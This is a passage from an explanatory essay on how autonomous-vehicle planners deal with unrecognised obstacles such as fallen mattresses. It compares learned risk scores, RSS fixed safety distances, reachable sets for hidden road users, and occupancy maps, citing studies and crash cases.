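The car drives on, although the true expected harm of doing so is about 250 times that of braking. Weighting collisions more heavily is a poor remedy. The car would brake for a score of 0.0005 only if a collision were weighted more than 1,999 times as heavily as a needless stop, and it would then also stop for every harmless object that scored between 0.0005 and 0.001.

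A milder response works better than either driving on or stopping fully. Suppose easing off the accelerator is a hundredth as bad as a needless stop and halves the expected harm, because a slower car does less damage and has more time to respond. At a score of 0.0005, easing off has an expected loss of about 0.26, compared with 0.50 for driving on and 1.00 for a full stop. The car therefore slows down even though its score for the mattress is far too low, which gives it more time to reassess the obstacle.

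The same calculation applies when braking comes too late to prevent a collision. If braking removes only a tenth of the harm, the threshold for braking rises from 0.001 to about 0.01, which is still low. By this calculation, Uber's rule in Tempe against braking hard when it could not prevent the collision was unjustified.

The ratio of 999 is an illustration, and the right figure depends on what the car might hit. For a collision that could kill someone, a designer might choose a ratio of a million, which would put the threshold at about one in a million. No developer has enough data on rare objects to estimate so small a risk reliably.

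### A minimum risk for unlabelled objects

Designers can guard against risk estimates that are too low by setting a minimum. For any object that the software has detected but not labelled, the planner could use the estimated risk or 0.002, whichever is larger. It would then use 0.002 for the mattress whose risk was estimated at 0.0005, and the car would brake.

If the car can only stop or drive on, and stops when estimated risk exceeds 0.001, then setting a minimum risk estimate above 0.001 for unlabelled objects makes it stop for every such object in its path. A minimum below 0.001 changes nothing. Any minimum high enough to matter therefore has the same effect as a fixed rule to stop. The minimum is more flexible if the planner can also slow the car down, because a small minimum can then make the car slow slightly.

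Whether the minimum is worthwhile depends on how many of the low-scoring objects are dangerous. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 unlabelled objects that score below the threshold, and 10 of them are dangerous. With the minimum in place, the cars make 9,990 needless stops and avoid 10 collisions, each as harmful as 999 needless stops, so the gain and the loss are equal. With 20 dangerous objects, the minimum would be clearly worthwhile, and with five it would do more harm than good. A developer therefore needs to know how many of the low-scoring objects its own fleet meets are dangerous, and how much harm a needless stop does.

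The minimum also doesn't apply to mislabelled objects. A mattress labelled "over-drivable" keeps its low score because it has a label. The same could be true of the utility pole that Waymo's robotaxi hit, but Waymo has not disclosed whether the software had labelled it. Applying a minimum to every object above a certain size would catch more of these errors but cause more needless stops.

### Scores that are right on average

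A risk score is calibrated if it matches how often objects turn out to be dangerous. For example, one in 2,000 of the objects that score 0.0005 should be dangerous. A score can be calibrated for a whole group of objects but badly wrong for a small part of it, as in this invented example, where every object scores 0.0005.

| Objects | Number | Dangerous | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags, leaves and other common debris | 99,900 | 30 | 0.0003 |
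| Mattresses | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| All | 100,000 | 50 | 0.0005 |

A developer who checks calibration across the whole group will find it perfect, although the risk score for mattresses is 400 times too low. Common debris makes up nearly all of the data, so slightly overstating its risk offsets the error for mattresses.

Checking mattresses separately would reveal the problem, but only if someone thinks to do it and has enough examples. Suppose a fleet has driven over 100 objects of a rare kind without harm. If the true risk were 0.03 per encounter, this would still happen about one time in 20. A hundred harmless encounters therefore cannot rule out a risk 30 times the threshold of 0.001. Ruling out a risk of 0.001 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 harmless encounters.

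A large fleet may eventually encounter 3,000 mattresses, but not 3,000 of every object that can fall off a truck. Developers can partly solve this problem by scoring objects by their properties instead of their names, as Aurora does, so that experience with sofa cushions can improve the score for a mattress. This works as long as the software correctly estimates those properties for objects it has never encountered, which developers can check by testing it on unusual objects.

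### Confidence and safety margins

A developer may not know which scores are wrong, but it can allow for the chance that any of them is. Suppose the software gives the mattress a risk of 0.0005, with a 1 per cent chance that it has misjudged the object and the true risk is 0.2. The planner should act on the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0025

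The estimated risk is above the threshold, so the car should brake. An error probability of about one in 400 is enough to reverse the decision. Low confidence is therefore a reason to slow down or leave a wider margin. The margin also has to cover errors in position, since the edge of a poorly measured object may be closer than it appears.

High confidence, however, is not a good reason to shrink the margin. Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on data from robots rather than cars in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*. A four-legged robot with a camera shared its description of an indoor scene with a small wheeled robot that had no camera. Among 973 detections, people had the highest average confidence (0.87) and were also the closest (0.91 m on average). Cabinets were almost as close (1.00 m) but had an average confidence of only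 0.61. If the margin had shrunk as confidence rose, the robots would have left the least room around people.

Confidence was also a weak guide to danger in general, explaining 9 per cent of the variation in the system's risk score, while distance to the nearest obstacle explained 37 per cent. These percentages will not apply to cars, because the risk score does not count collisions and the data cover only 65 seconds of robots moving at an average of 0.09 m/s. But confidence is probably a poor guide for cars too, because people are easy to recognise and important to avoid. Dwedar and colleagues instead added separate allowances for the robot's size, its position error, the perception error and the delay before it acts. When a detection came without a usable confidence value, they treated it as highly uncertain rather than discarding it.

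### Counting the errors that change the plan

If the planner acts on estimates, developers need to know which errors in those estimates matter. Standard tests of perception software weight a missed car in a distant car park about as heavily as a missed car directly ahead. Philion and colleagues proposed weighting each error by how much it changes the plan.

Their method runs the same planner twice, once with the true objects in the scene and once with the objects that the perception software reported. Each run gives a probability for every square of a grid around the car at each moment over the next few seconds. The method then compares the two sets of probabilities. If *P* is the probability of a square with the true objects and *Q* its probability with the reported ones, the difference at each moment is

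D = sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all squares

The final score adds up these differences over time, and it is zero if the errors leave the plan unchanged. As a simplified example, suppose the planner has only two options and gives a 90 per cent chance of continuing and a 10 per cent chance of stopping. If the perception software falsely detects a car just ahead and the chances change to 10 and 90 per cent, D is 1.76. If it falsely detects a car 30 m behind and the chances change to 89 and 11 per cent, D is about 0.0005.

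The researchers then picked 75 scenes in which their planner-based score and a standard one differed on which set of errors was more dangerous, and collected 730 judgements from online workers. The workers agreed with the planner-based score 79 per cent of the time. This is decent evidence that the score matches common sense, although some workers' comments showed that they had misunderstood the task.

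The weakness is that the score depends on the planner. If a planner ignores mattresses, failing to detect one will not change its plan, so the error will not affect the score. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, warn that developers should verify the planner first and compare scores only if they come from the same planner. The true objects in the test by Philion and colleagues also came from just ten labelled classes, so missing an object outside those classes would not have affected the score either.

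*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) applies the same idea while the car is driving. The software first searches the camera image quickly at low resolution. It then inserts imaginary vehicle-sized objects at points on the road and records where one would change the planner's action. It searches those areas again at higher resolution, along with any detected objects that the current action depends on, and repeats the process until there is nothing new to check.

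The main tests used a simple planner that keeps going, slows down or brakes hard, depending on the deceleration needed to stop short of an object in the car's path. It slows down when that deceleration reaches 1 m/s² and brakes hard when it reaches 3.5 m/s². The required deceleration for a stationary object is *v*²/(2*d*), so a car at 10 m/s would have to slow down for anything within 50 m and brake hard for anything within about 14 m. The software therefore has to check 50 m of road while the car keeps going. Once the car is slowing down, only an object within about 14 m would change its action, and once it is braking hard, no object would.

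On three driving datasets, the method chose the same action as a full high-resolution search in 97.5 to 98.7 per cent of frames, while processing about a quarter of the pixels. Agreement was easy in most frames because they needed no braking. Frames in which the quick search had missed the most important object are a better test. In those frames, the method agreed with the full search 13 to 17 percentage points more often than a search of the whole image at a moderately higher resolution did. In simulated driving, the method braked hard needlessly 3.07 times per run, compared with 3.97 for the full search, and did not miss more of the necessary stops.

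Pham Cong and colleagues also prove that, for certain simple planners, the method always gives the same action as the full search. The proof assumes that the software detects the same objects in a cropped image as in the whole one and that the crops cover every area that matters. These assumptions hold only approximately for real images. The full search can also be wrong. The method found between 41 and 75 per cent of the important objects that the quick search had missed, and the full search missed most of the rest too. The method helps more with missed objects than with misjudged ones. If the second search gives a mattress the same wrong label as the first, the car's plan stays the same.

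## The case for fixed margins around every solid object

Supporters of fixed margins argue that a car must be able to stop short of any solid object in its lane, whether its software estimates the risk at 0.2 or 0.0005.

### The duty to stop within clear road

Human drivers have had a similar duty for nearly a century. Pennsylvania's Vehicle Code of 1929 prohibited driving too fast to stop within "the assured clear distance ahead". In *Stark v. Fullerton Trucking Co*, a woman argued that she could recover damages because her husband had not expected to find stalled cars at that point. The court disagreed because the rule implies that a driver always watches the road ahead. The 1968 *Convention on Road Traffic*, an international treaty, likewise requires drivers to be able to stop "within his range of forward vision and short of any foreseeable obstruction".

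The duty turns the length of visible clear road into a speed limit. Solving the stopping-distance formula d = vt + v²/(2a) for speed gives

v = a(√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

A car that starts braking after 0.5 s and slows at 7 m/s² may travel at up to 23 m/s when it can see 50 m of clear road. If fog cuts the view to 20 m, the limit falls below 14 m/s. The calculation is the same for a mattress, a cow or a machine part that no one has ever photographed, so it does not depend on whether the training data included the object.

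Anyone can also read and check such a rule. An inspector can work through the arithmetic by hand, but cannot tell from a neural network's weights how the network will treat a mattress. After a crash, investigators can compare the distance in the car's log with the distance the rule required and determine whether the car complied. They cannot make this comparison with Waymo's damage score because it is undefined.

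Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a statistical argument. They put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving and want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving alone would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and every change to the planning software would mean starting again. Waymo's 200 million miles are less than 1 per cent of that distance, but well over the 30 million miles that the same calculation gives for showing that a car matches human drivers, so the argument depends on the stricter target.

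The treaty also prohibits driving abnormally slowly without proper cause and braking abruptly when safety does not require it. Human drivers have always had to balance the duty to stop against these prohibitions, and a car that follows a fixed margin must too.

### The RSS distance formula

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that makes the duty precise. It starts from five rules that most drivers would accept: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where you cannot see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

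The first rule becomes a minimum distance between the front of one car and the back of whatever is ahead of it:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

- v_r is the speed of the rear car.
- v_f is the speed of the car or object in front.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will apply afterwards.
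- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the one in front.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, on the pessimistic assumption that it is speeding up. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while it brakes. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

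A mattress is stationary, so the last term is zero. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s, takes 0.5 s to respond and may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. It covers 10 m plus 0.25 m before braking, and reaches 21 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 21²/8, or 55.1 m, so the safe distance is about 65 m. If it brakes at 7 m/s², the safe distance is about 42 m. The simpler formula gave 39 m for the same braking, and the extra 3 m allow for the acceleration.

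The formula requires a position and a speed, but no label or risk score. A robotaxi pulling over at 3 m/s and set to brake at 4 m/s² would have to start responding just under 4 m from a utility pole in its path, however low a risk its software assigned to the pole.

The formula squares the measured speed, so large errors in it affect the safe distance disproportionately more than small ones. If b_max is 10 m/s² and the tracker wrongly reports that the mattress is drifting forward at 5 m/s, the safe distance shrinks by only 1.25 m. If the tracker reports 20 m/s, as it might after confusing the mattress with a car further ahead, the distance shrinks by 20 m.

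### Why a car that complies is not to blame

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the distance is below the minimum. For the next ρ seconds, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again. If it stops before then, it may not set off until the distance is safe.

The proof that this prevents the rear car from hitting the front one works by induction, showing that each safe moment leads to another without a collision in between. The cars start a safe distance apart. Before they could collide, that distance would have to shrink to the minimum safe distance. At that instant, the rear car has exactly the room that the formula allows for the worst case.

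If there is still a gap between the cars when both have stopped, they cannot have touched while braking. This is because b_max is larger than b_min, so once the two cars reach the same speed, the front one becomes the slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The response therefore ends with either a safe distance or a stationary car that has hit nothing. That car sets off again only when the distance is safe, and the same argument then applies.

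Under RSS, a driver is responsible for a collision if they failed to make the required response. A car that always complies can still be in a crash, for example when it is boxed in on a motorway and another car swerves into it, but it will not be to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that if every road user complied, there would be no collisions.

If a car detects a stationary mattress at a safe distance and responds as required, the proof guarantees that the car will not hit it, not just that the car would be free of blame. This is because a stationary mattress, unlike a car ahead, cannot brake harder than expected. The proof does not cover a mattress that falls off a truck 15 m ahead, because the car was never at a safe distance from it.

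A similar formula sets a minimum sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short. Traffic therefore need not stop for a mattress on the hard shoulder. When several objects are nearby, the car calculates an acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest. These limits do not conflict, because RSS never requires a car to speed up to get away from one behind it.

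### Who chooses the numbers

The formula is exact, but someone has to supply its parameters. This table uses the same car at 20 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration.

| Braking the car counts on | Stationary object | Car ahead at 20 m/s that may brake at 8 m/s² | Car ahead at 20 m/s that may brake at 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 65.4 m | 40.4 m | 45.4 m |
| 7 m/s² | 41.8 m | 16.8 m | 21.8 m |

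The shortest and longest distances differ by a factor of almost four, and the proof holds for each as long as its assumptions do. A developer who counts on braking at 7 m/s² assumes the road will be dry enough. One who expects the car in front to brake at no more than 8 m/s² accepts that a car with better brakes will occasionally break the guarantee. Assuming unlimited braking would remove that risk, but the self-driving car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally.

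Fixed margins still depend on a judgement about acceptable risk, as a learned score does, but they express it in a few numbers that people can see and argue about. I think that is an advantage, though a smaller one than the word "proof" suggests.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the numbers. So far, the industry has standard 2846 from the engineering association IEEE (2022), which defines the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models for a set of driving scenarios. The assumptions cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) defines as technically possible and having a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. The overview also cites a rare case in which a regulation set a number, allowing automatic lane-keeping systems to assume that a vehicle in front brakes at no more than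 10 m/s².

The standard remains active. According to IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group May 2026 Status Report* (2026), an approved draft of an amendment, 2846a, was on sale, and the group planned to issue the formal version that summer. The amendment adds lane-change scenarios and more kinds of road users. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, came out in April 2025 and covers how to find and test suitable values for the standard's assumptions.

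Eight companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, vote in the working group, and regulators occasionally attend as observers. The companies are therefore voting on assumptions that they themselves have to work with. They know the engineering best, but they also have a commercial reason to prefer shorter distances.

The standard is of limited use for unrecognised obstacles. IEEE excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. It also deals with how road users behave. A mattress behaves very predictably, but it is hard to tell apart from a person lying in the road.

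### Reachable sets

The RSS distance formula suits vehicles that follow one another along a lane. A reachable set is a more general tool. It contains all positions that an object could occupy by a given time under stated limits on its motion, and a planner can build and use one as follows:

1. Write down what is known about the object now, as ranges: where it might be, how fast it might be moving and in which direction.
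2. Set limits on its motion, such as a maximum acceleration, a maximum speed and no reversing.
3. Move the ranges forward in time. An object that starts at speed v and can accelerate at up to a in any direction will, after t seconds, be inside a circle whose centre is vt ahead and whose radius is ½at².
4. Draw a polygon around all the circles for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second. The polygon may be too large but never too small.
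5. Cut away the parts that the object could reach only by leaving its lane or breaking another stated limit.
6. Repeat for later intervals, and reject any planned path that touches a polygon during its interval.

The sets grow quickly: for a car travelling at 10 m/s with an acceleration limit of 10 m/s², the radius is 0.2 m after 0.2 s, 5 m after one second and 20 m after two. Planners therefore compute the sets only for the time their own car needs to reach a safe state, and use the lane and speed limits in steps 2 and 5 to keep the sets small enough to be useful.

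Those limits can still depend on what the object is. A mattress stays where it is, a car mostly follows its lane and a pedestrian can set off in any direction. If the software does not know which of these it has detected, the cautious choice is to allow for all of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume an acceleration of 2 m/s² for a standing pedestrian. At that rate, an unidentified object at the roadside could be anywhere within 5 m after 2.25 seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. A car that allowed for this much movement would have to slow down for every unidentified object on the pavement, including bin bags.

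### Hidden road users

A car that can stop within the road it sees can avoid a mattress, but it may still hit a cyclist who rides out from behind a van. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, cite three Waymo collisions of this kind from 2023 and 2024, involving a car at a junction, a cyclist and a vehicle turning left, each hidden by other vehicles. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) notes that planners which only keep to observed free space generally do not model the worst that an unseen moving obstacle could do.

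Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, used reachable sets to check whether a car's plan is safe when its view is blocked or its sensors' range is limited. They wanted the car to follow its plan only while it can prove the plan safe, which reverses the usual approach of following a plan until the car notices a risk.

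The method overlays the sensors' field of view on a map of the lanes. Wherever a lane enters that area from outside, a vehicle could be just out of view. The software ignores lanes that never meet the car's route and those whose traffic must give way. At each remaining edge, it places an imaginary vehicle that could be anywhere along the edge, at any speed from zero to 10 per cent over the limit, and calculates its reachable set.

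Every tenth of a second, the planner proposes a path that consists of the next tenth of a second of intended driving followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre. If the whole path stays clear of the reachable sets, the car goes ahead. Otherwise the planner tries something slower, and if nothing works, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous round, which has already passed the check. This is the same induction as in RSS, because the car always has a proven fail-safe manoeuvre in reserve. That manoeuvre need not be a stop, since a car merging into traffic may be in more danger if it halts halfway.

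Orzechowski and colleagues simulated three junctions. At the first, a container hid traffic on the main road until the car was about 2 m from merging. A planner that ignored hidden vehicles did not slow down for the first 2.1 seconds, then braked as hard as it could but could not avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted. With the new method, the car stopped and gave way. If no vehicle had been coming, it could have continued after slowing from 9 m/s to about 2.4 m/s.

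A careful driver would also nearly stop at a blind junction, so the first result is not excessive caution. At the third junction, however, a passing vehicle blocked the view of a side road that the car had partly seen a moment before. The method kept no record of what the car had seen, so it treated the hidden stretch as if another vehicle could be anywhere in it, and the car slowed down more than it needed to.

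*Foresee the Unseen* (Gaspar Sanchez, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) uses successive observations to work out which hidden parts of the road must still be empty. Suppose the nearest 30 m of a side road was empty one second ago, just before a van blocked the view. If the speed limit is 14 m/s and we allow 10 per cent for speeding, a car just beyond that stretch can have advanced at most 15.4 m, so the nearest 14.6 m must still be empty. After two seconds the car could have covered the whole stretch, and the earlier observation no longer helps.

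In simulated junctions, this reasoning significantly shortened crossing times without reducing safety. Gaspar Sanchez and colleagues also described the hidden obstacle as a set of moving points instead of a vehicle of known size, so the method covers obstacles of any shape. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) applies a stricter version of the memory test. It keeps a possible hidden vehicle only if that vehicle could have followed a path that stayed out of view in every earlier frame.

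The planner that Nyberg and colleagues published in July 2026 improves the ride but not the safety guarantee. It builds a tree of possible speed profiles for the next five seconds and keeps only the branches that meet two conditions. The "hope" condition requires a branch to avoid a collision if visible traffic behaves as predicted and nobody emerges from a hidden area. The "prepare" condition requires that at the end of each step the car could still brake to a stop without hitting anything, whatever other road users did within their limits. The planner then chooses the remaining branch with the smoothest ride and the speed closest to the target.

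A simulated test used a road over a crest, where the visible distance fell from 50 m to 15 m. The car's target speed was 15 m/s, and it could brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s, so it needed 25.5 m to stop from that speed. By my calculation, it had to slow to about 11 m/s to be able to stop within the 15 m visible at the top.

| Planner | Approach to the crest | If a stationary vehicle is hidden there |
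|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden vehicles | keeps close to its target speed | cannot stop in time |
| Same planner, with a check that can force braking | brakes hard after two seconds, then speeds up sharply until the check intervenes again | stops just in time |
| Tree-based planner | slows down early | stops in time |

The second and third planners are equally safe in this test, but the second brakes hard on an empty road. Much of what passengers would dislike about a strict rule may therefore come from the planner failing to anticipate the rule. The test simulated one lane with no steering, so it shows that the idea works but not how much it would help in a city.

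RSS's rule for hidden objects is more lenient than the clear-distance duty. A car may assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. Without this assumption, a car following another at 30 m/s would have to stay at least 45 m behind, even if it could brake at 10 m/s², and motorway drivers often leave less than that.

The assumption fails when the car in front swerves round an obstacle at the last moment. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the second 21.8 m behind the first, as the table allows, and the first swerves round a mattress. If the first car is 4.5 m long, the mattress is now about 26 m ahead of the second car, which needs 42 m to stop. RSS requires the second car to swerve too if it safely can. If it cannot, and it brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second, it will hit the mattress at about 13 m/s without having broken any rule.

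### Acting on the worst state that fits the reading

All these methods assume that the measured positions of visible objects are correct. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) try to extend a guarantee to cases where the measurements may be wrong. Their software replaces the perception output with the riskiest situation that could have produced it.

Suppose the perception software reports a vehicle 30 m ahead, and past errors show that the true distance may be anything from 22 to 34 m. The controller then acts as if the vehicle were 22 m away. Miao and colleagues drove a simulated car for three hours in 20 kinds of weather and recorded about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs. They trained a neural network on these pairs to estimate the range of possible true states for any output. While the car is driving, the software discards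 states from which no safe action remains and passes the most dangerous remaining state to the controller.

The tests covered three controllers on three stretches of road in six kinds of weather, for a total of 54 scenarios. The car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. With perfect measurements, all 54 runs were safe. With measurements from the learned perception software, only nine were safe, all in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and in those runs the car took on average 2.8 per cent longer to finish than with perfect measurements.

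The comparison before the correction is perhaps the most useful result for judging fixed margins. The controllers already used the RSS formula for emergency braking, but it did not prevent failures when the measurements were bad. The rule was the same in all 54 scenarios, and only the quality of its input changed. Some of the failures may have been lane departures, which the formula does not address, and the researchers deliberately chose extreme weather for five of the six conditions.

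The guarantee for the correction holds only if the true state is always within the network's estimated range of possible states. On test data from new scenarios, 91.2 per cent of readings met this condition. Miao and colleagues found readings that did not meet it in all 12 of the runs that the correction failed to rescue. No score can relax the method's rule, but the rule acts on a learned range that can be wrong.

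It also requires that hazards can be ranked, so that an action that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the milder ones. That is reasonable when only the distance to one vehicle matters, but less so when steering away from a mattress brings the car closer to a cyclist. In these tests, the description of the road contained only the lane and one vehicle ahead, so it could not include a mattress.

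### When the rule depends on the label

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say their proof covers only what they call nominal safety, meaning that the car makes safe decisions if its hardware and software work without error. They address perception errors separately, with a calculation for several sensor systems. Nyberg and colleagues assume that the software correctly detects and tracks every visible object. They suggest that future versions could allow for mistakes by treating a thin strip at the edge of the visible area as hidden.

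A proof of this kind covers only the objects in the planner's input. Whether it covers a mattress depends on where in the software the rule applies. Autoware's stopping module, for instance, first checks whether the object's type calls for a stop. If that check skips objects with a label such as "over-drivable", a distance rule placed after it will never run for a mattress with that label, and the car will drive into the mattress while keeping the required margin from the objects the rule does cover.

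The input can also be wrong in less obvious ways, as it was in Tempe. A sideways margin depends on how fast the object is approaching the lane, and Uber's software lost the woman's speed whenever it relabelled her, so a rule would often have received a speed of zero. It would have started braking late, though probably sooner than Uber's software did, because RSS also allows for sudden sideways movement.

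Supporters of fixed margins can answer that this is a reason to apply the rule before any labelling. The rule could require the car to be able to stop for any unclassified cluster of lidar points in its path. Labels could still increase the margin, for example around children, but never reduce it. This version would have a good chance of covering both the mattress and the utility pole.

A fixed margin around every object would also apply to exhaust clouds, drifting bags and heaps of leaves, and at 20 m/s the car would start braking for them from up to 65 m away. To exempt them, the software would again have to estimate whether each object is solid, and that estimate can also be wrong about a mattress. The margin can be no more reliable than the software's record of which parts of the road are occupied, and that record has to include objects the software cannot name.

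## The case for planning without object labels

A finite list of object labels is unlikely to cover everything that could fall off a truck. Supporters of occupancy maps attribute many missed obstacles to planners' dependence on labels. They would first give the planner a map of which space is occupied, because a car should rarely drive through occupied space, whatever is in it.

The best argument for planning without object labels is that lidar measures distance directly. A return from 30 m ahead is evidence that something is there, even if no engineer anticipated that kind of object.

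An occupancy map also allows the planner to use a stretch of road only when there is evidence that it is free. A planner that relies on an object list treats the road as clear by default. A mattress enters the list only after the software has turned its lidar points into an object and kept that object through every filter, so the planner misses the mattress if any of these steps fails.

Maps also preserve awkward shapes, such as a ladder sticking out of a van, which a standard box for "van" would cut off. In Tempe, a change of label erased an object's history, which cannot happen when there are no labels. A planner that received the utility pole in the Waymo case as filled space would have had no damage score to act on.

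### Filling one cell

An occupancy map divides the area around the car into small cells, often squares seen from above. For each lidar scan, the software traces every beam from the sensor to the point where it hit something. The beam is evidence that the cells along its path are free and that the cell at its end is filled. It gives no information about the cells beyond that point.

To combine the evidence from many scans, the software can convert the probability *p* that a cell is filled into log-odds:

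L = ln(p/(1 − p))

L is zero when *p* is 0.5 and rises as the cell becomes more likely to be filled. On this scale the software can update a cell by addition. Suppose one return from a cell would by itself raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.7, and one beam passing through would lower it to 0.4. A return then adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and a passing beam adds ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. A cell at the edge of a mattress might produce two returns before a third beam passes through the cell, just over the mattress.

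| Measurement | Added to L | New L | Probability that the cell is filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0 | 0.50 |
| Return | +0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Return | +0.85 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| Beam passes through | −0.41 | 1.29 | 0.78 |

The third measurement weakens the evidence for the mattress but does not cancel it. Adding the values is valid only if the measurements' errors are independent. If a wet road causes the same false return in every scan, the map soon shows an obstacle that does not exist.

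Evidence of free space also builds up. After 20 scans of clear road, L is −8.1. If a mattress then lands in that cell, it takes ten returns to bring L above zero, or one second at ten scans per second. Designers can prevent this by setting a minimum for L. With a minimum of −2, three returns are enough.

### Why a cell is unknown

A 0.5 probability that a cell is occupied can mean that the sensors have never observed it or that their measurements conflict. The categorised grid that Jiménez-Bermejo and colleagues published in 2024 distinguishes these cases by storing three numbers for each cell that add up to one: the evidence that the cell is occupied, the evidence that it is free, and the remainder, which is unknown. A cell that no sensor has observed has the values 0, 0 and 1, while one with conflicting measurements might have 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The software checks for occupied space first,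 so a cell with strong evidence both ways counts as occupied.

The grid then labels each unknown cell with possible causes:

- The cell is outside the sensors' field of view.
- The cell is in view, but the system could not confirm that it was filled, or that it was free, even in ideal conditions.
- No beam with valid data crossed the cell in the latest scan.
- An obstacle hides the cell. The obstacle may be static, moving or too poorly measured to tell.

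If none of these applies, the cause is "other". The distinctions matter because the car should respond differently to each cause. For example, it will soon be able to see behind a passing van even if it stays still, but it has to move to see behind a wall.

Jiménez-Bermejo and colleagues tested the grid on a real car with a simple four-layer lidar. The area where the car could confirm free road was much smaller than the area where it could detect obstacles, so a distant stretch of road with no obstacle on the map may not be clear. In another scene, the grid labelled a patch of road ahead as unknown without identifying the cause, which was a slope that the beams hit early. The tests did not include a planner that used these labels, so we don't know how much the labels would improve driving.

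A planner also needs an assumption about what unknown space contains. *Planning for unknown objects by an autonomous vehicle* (Frazzoli and Qin, 2019), a patent from the self-driving company nuTonomy, describes adding imaginary stationary or moving objects there. The software can base their type, size and speed on objects the car has observed before. The patent specifies that these objects should not fill the unknown space, presumably because the car could then hardly move. Planning this way can therefore still involve guessing at object labels.

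### Learned occupancy from cameras

A camera does not measure distance, so the software has to estimate it. In *Dr.Occ* (2026), one network estimates the depth of every pixel. The software combines this with the camera's position and optics to place each pixel in space, and marks the cell it falls in. About 90 per cent of cells are empty, so a second network concentrates on the marked ones and refines them with images from several cameras.

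Small errors in depth matter. If the software misjudges the distance to an object 20 m ahead by 10 per cent, it places the object 2 m, or five 0.4 m cells, from its true position.

*CGOcc* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes one of the newest systems. It uses six cameras and divides a space 80 m long, 80 m wide and 6.4 m high into 640,000 cells. The software starts with 7,200 soft-edged blobs, each with a position, a shape and a probability for each of 17 labels, and combines the blobs that overlap a cell. The last step can change the cell's most likely label but not the probability that the cell is filled. Supporters of occupancy want this separation because doubt about what an object is then cannot make the system treat its space as empty.

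Researchers score these systems by overlap, the number of correctly filled cells divided by the number filled in either the prediction or the true scene. If an object fills ten cells and the software marks ten as filled, eight of them correctly, the overlap is 8/12, or 67 per cent. The table compares CGOcc with Dr.Occ and *FDR-Occ* (2026), another camera-based system, on the same set of street scenes.

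| System | Overlap for filled space, whatever the label | Average overlap across labels | Overlap for "others" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGOcc | 56.3% | 31.1% | 10.5% |
| FDR-Occ, with one past image per camera | 72.1% | 42.2% | 14.2% |
| Dr.Occ, added to an existing system | 72.9% | 43.4% | 14.9% |

All three systems are much better at finding filled space than at naming what fills it, but the first column is misleading as evidence for planning without labels. The test counts the road surface, buildings and vegetation as filled space, and these take up so much of a street that a system could score well even if it missed all objects such as mattresses.

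The label "others" has the lowest score in all three systems. That is worrying, but a cell also counts as wrong if the software correctly marks it as occupied but labels it a barrier. The safety of a planner that ignores labels depends on how often the software misses such objects altogether, and these scores do not separate those misses from wrong labels.

The size of the cells is also a problem. A mattress 20 cm thick is only half as high as a cell, so it may share its cell with the road beneath it. The software gives each cell only one label, and if that label is "driveable surface", the mattress will be missing from the map. At this resolution, even an occupancy map depends on labels to separate a low obstacle from the road.

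However, training does not have to rely on a fixed list of object names. *LegoOcc++* (2026) learns shape from scenes whose annotations do not include object labels, and it can name objects using an open-ended vocabulary. On indoor scenes, the original LegoOcc reached an overlap of 59.5 per cent for filled space and an average of 21.1 per cent across labels. LegoOcc++ improved on both.

### Planning with predicted occupancy

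A planner also needs a prediction of which cells will be filled a few seconds from now. *OccDriver* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that first proposes six rough paths. For each one, it predicts which cells the car and other road users will fill over the next eight seconds if the car takes that path. It then uses these predictions to refine the paths.

Training penalises the planner if its path comes within 2 m of cells that other road users will probably occupy. For the first two seconds, the penalty also covers what each important road user might do individually, in case one of them departs from the most likely joint outcome.

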